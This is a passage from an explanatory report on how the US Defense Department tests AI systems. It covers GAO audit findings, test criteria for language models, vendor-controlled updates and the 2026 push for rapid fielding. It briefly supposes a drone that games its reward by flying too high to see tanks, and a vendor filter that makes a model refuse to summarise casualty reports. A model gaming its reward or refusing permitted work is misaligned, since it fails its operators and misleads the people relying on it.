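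The audit covered only eight programmes in detail, but its findings on policy apply to the whole department. Its 13 recommendations would involve testers earlier, require iterative test plans and secure regular feedback from users. GAO recorded these responses as of March 2026:

| Policy to change | Recommendations | Response | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department-wide test policy | 3 | Agreed | End of 2026 |
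| Department-wide acquisition policy | 1 | Agreed | January 2028 |
| Air Force | 3 | Partly agreed | End of 2026 |
| Army | 3 | Agreed | End of 2027 |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one | End of 2027 for two, no date for the third |

The Navy rejected a requirement for formal agreements on continuing user feedback. It plans instead to recommend, but not require, that programme managers invite fleet representatives to join their test working groups.

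In November 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered wider changes to weapons buying, including less test oversight. GAO did not assess these changes because it had already sent the department its draft. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department had still not fully carried out GAO's recommendations on iterative development.

### Why the manual leaves out generative AI

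The Defense Department excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning from its AI manual because it did not consider the test procedures for them mature. It plans to update the manual once those procedures mature.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, instead of learning from labelled examples. Suppose the drone learned its search route this way. Testers would need a simulator or real flights, not just stored pictures, because each turn determines what the camera sees next. The reward might also be a poor measure of how well the mission went. A drone rewarded for the area it covers could learn to fly so high that it can no longer make out tanks.

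Generative AI produces new text, pictures or other content, so testers often have no single correct answer to compare its output with. The manual's exclusion of generative AI is not quite consistent, because the manual also requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which it defines as *generated* content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

The general instruction on operational testing still covers excluded systems bought through the department's acquisition process, but the AI manual's specific requirements, such as an independent test dataset, don't apply to them. Programmes have to rely instead on outside evaluators, the terms of each contract and guidance from the department's central AI office.

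The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 also adds broader standards. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, explain that the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. Officials still have to translate terms such as "reliable" into numerical requirements.

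### Which criteria fail for a language model

If the army wanted a language model to summarise reports from its drone crews, only some of the criteria for the image model would still work.

| Criterion | For the image model | For the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit | Share of vehicles missed | Works only with a narrow task and a scoring guide |
| Operating envelope | Terrain, light and height | Fails if users can type any request |
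| Independent test data | Pictures the developer has never had | Hard to verify if the vendor will not disclose its training data |
| Prohibition | Software keeps the drone in its area | Can block an action, such as sending an order, but not every false statement |
| Comparison | Soldiers searching the same video | Works with staff summarising the same reports |
| Edge of the envelope | Withdrawal in snow or fog | Requires the model to decline questions it cannot answer |
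| Fixed version | The army holds the parameters | Fails if the vendor can change the model remotely |

A report has many acceptable summaries, so testers have to define errors that graders can recognise. They might count a summary as wrong if it leaves out an enemy position or adds one that is not in the report. Graders will still disagree on some summaries, so the army has to decide before the test whether one objection is enough to fail a summary or both graders must object. If two graders each fail 50 of 1,000 summaries, but only 20 of those are the same, the error rate is 8 percent under the first rule and 2 percent under the second.

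A general-purpose model also has no fixed task. A soldier can ask for a summary of a report or for a safe road in the same chat window, but good summaries are weak evidence that the model can recommend a safe road. The army could accept the model only for summaries and enforce this with a form that takes a report and returns a summary beside the original. Giving soldiers an open chat window would require much broader evidence.

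Small changes in how a question is worded can change a language model's answer. Suppose testers put 200 questions to the model in five wordings each, and it answers 95 percent correctly in each wording. The share of questions it answers correctly in all five could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. The 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent trials, because they concern only 200 questions.

### Updates controlled by a vendor

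When a vendor runs the model on its own computers, it can replace an accepted version without involving the army. The army could detect some changes by sending the same questions every day and comparing the answers, but it would miss changes that affect only other questions. A stronger safeguard is a contract that requires the vendor to keep the version fixed, give notice of any change and keep the old version available until testers have finished with the new one.

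According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the June memorandum is meant to stop companies disabling, degrading or materially modifying a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. How well it does this depends on what counts as a material modification. A vendor might consider a new content filter too minor to report, although it could make the model refuse to summarise descriptions of casualties. Approval protects users only if the official who gives it has seen regression test results.

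A vendor's control over its model became an issue in the 2026 court dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Testers would face the same difficulty with any vendor that could alter a model after acceptance.

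### The January 2026 strategy

The government also wants vendors to update their models quickly. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Hegseth ordered arrangements that would let the Defense Department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models.

Thirty days is enough to test a narrow task if the questions and graders are ready. Suppose ten days remain after installation and security checks, and six graders each judge 30 summaries a day. If two graders judge each summary, they could assess 900 in total. Spread over 20 tasks, the same effort would cover only 45 examples of each, and even 45 faultless results would rule out only error rates above about 6 percent. A 30-day schedule would also leave little time to find out how crews' behaviour changes over weeks of use.

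The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board could not waive the law requiring major programmes to complete operational testing before full production. But the AI manual is a department rule, so the board could probably waive requirements found only there, such as the independent test dataset. The manual requires the test director to approve exceptions on listed programmes, but the memorandum does not mention the director.

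The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees developmental testing and the central AI office. That official is therefore responsible for promoting AI, checking its early tests and removing rules that slow it down. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth said that barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks".

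The strategy does provide for evidence from use. It calls for continuous field experiments with feedback "within days not years", and bases future funding mainly on usage and mission impact. But usage is a poor measure of reliability, since soldiers may use a convenient tool heavily without noticing its errors.

### What delay costs

Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Helfrich made a similar case for the CCA, arguing that troops gain far more from "an 85% solution" now than from a perfect one that never arrives. Delay is a real problem. GAO's 2026 assessment found that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. But the choice is usually between fielding a system now and fielding it some months later, not between now and never. It also matters whether the missing 15 percent is a feature due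 next year or a failure nobody has found, because crews can plan only around the gaps they know about.

Testing is often not the main cause of delay. According to GAO's December audit, tests tend to expose programmes that began with unrealistic plans. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the department's fast route with immature technology, according to the 2026 assessment.

The main argument against skipping tests is that troops then discover the failures in combat. How much this matters depends on how soon they would notice. Suppose soldiers without the drone miss 30 percent of vehicles, and with a sound drone they miss 8 percent. There is a one in five chance that the drone has a hidden defect, which would raise the rate to 60 percent because crews no longer search for themselves. The army meets 1,000 vehicles a month, a two-month test would find the defect, and the developer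 could correct it at once. If troops would otherwise take *d* months to notice it, the expected number of vehicles missed in a year is:

test first: 2 × 300 + 10 × 80 = 1,400

field now: 12 × 80 + 0.2 × 520 × d = 960 + 104d

Fielding the drone immediately is better if troops would notice the defect within about four months. They might notice a crash on the first day, but often nothing shows that the drone has missed a tank. If prepared test data and trained crews cut the test to two weeks, fielding immediately is better only if troops would notice the defect within about a month. The army could also field a few drones during the test if their crews keep searching the video by eye.
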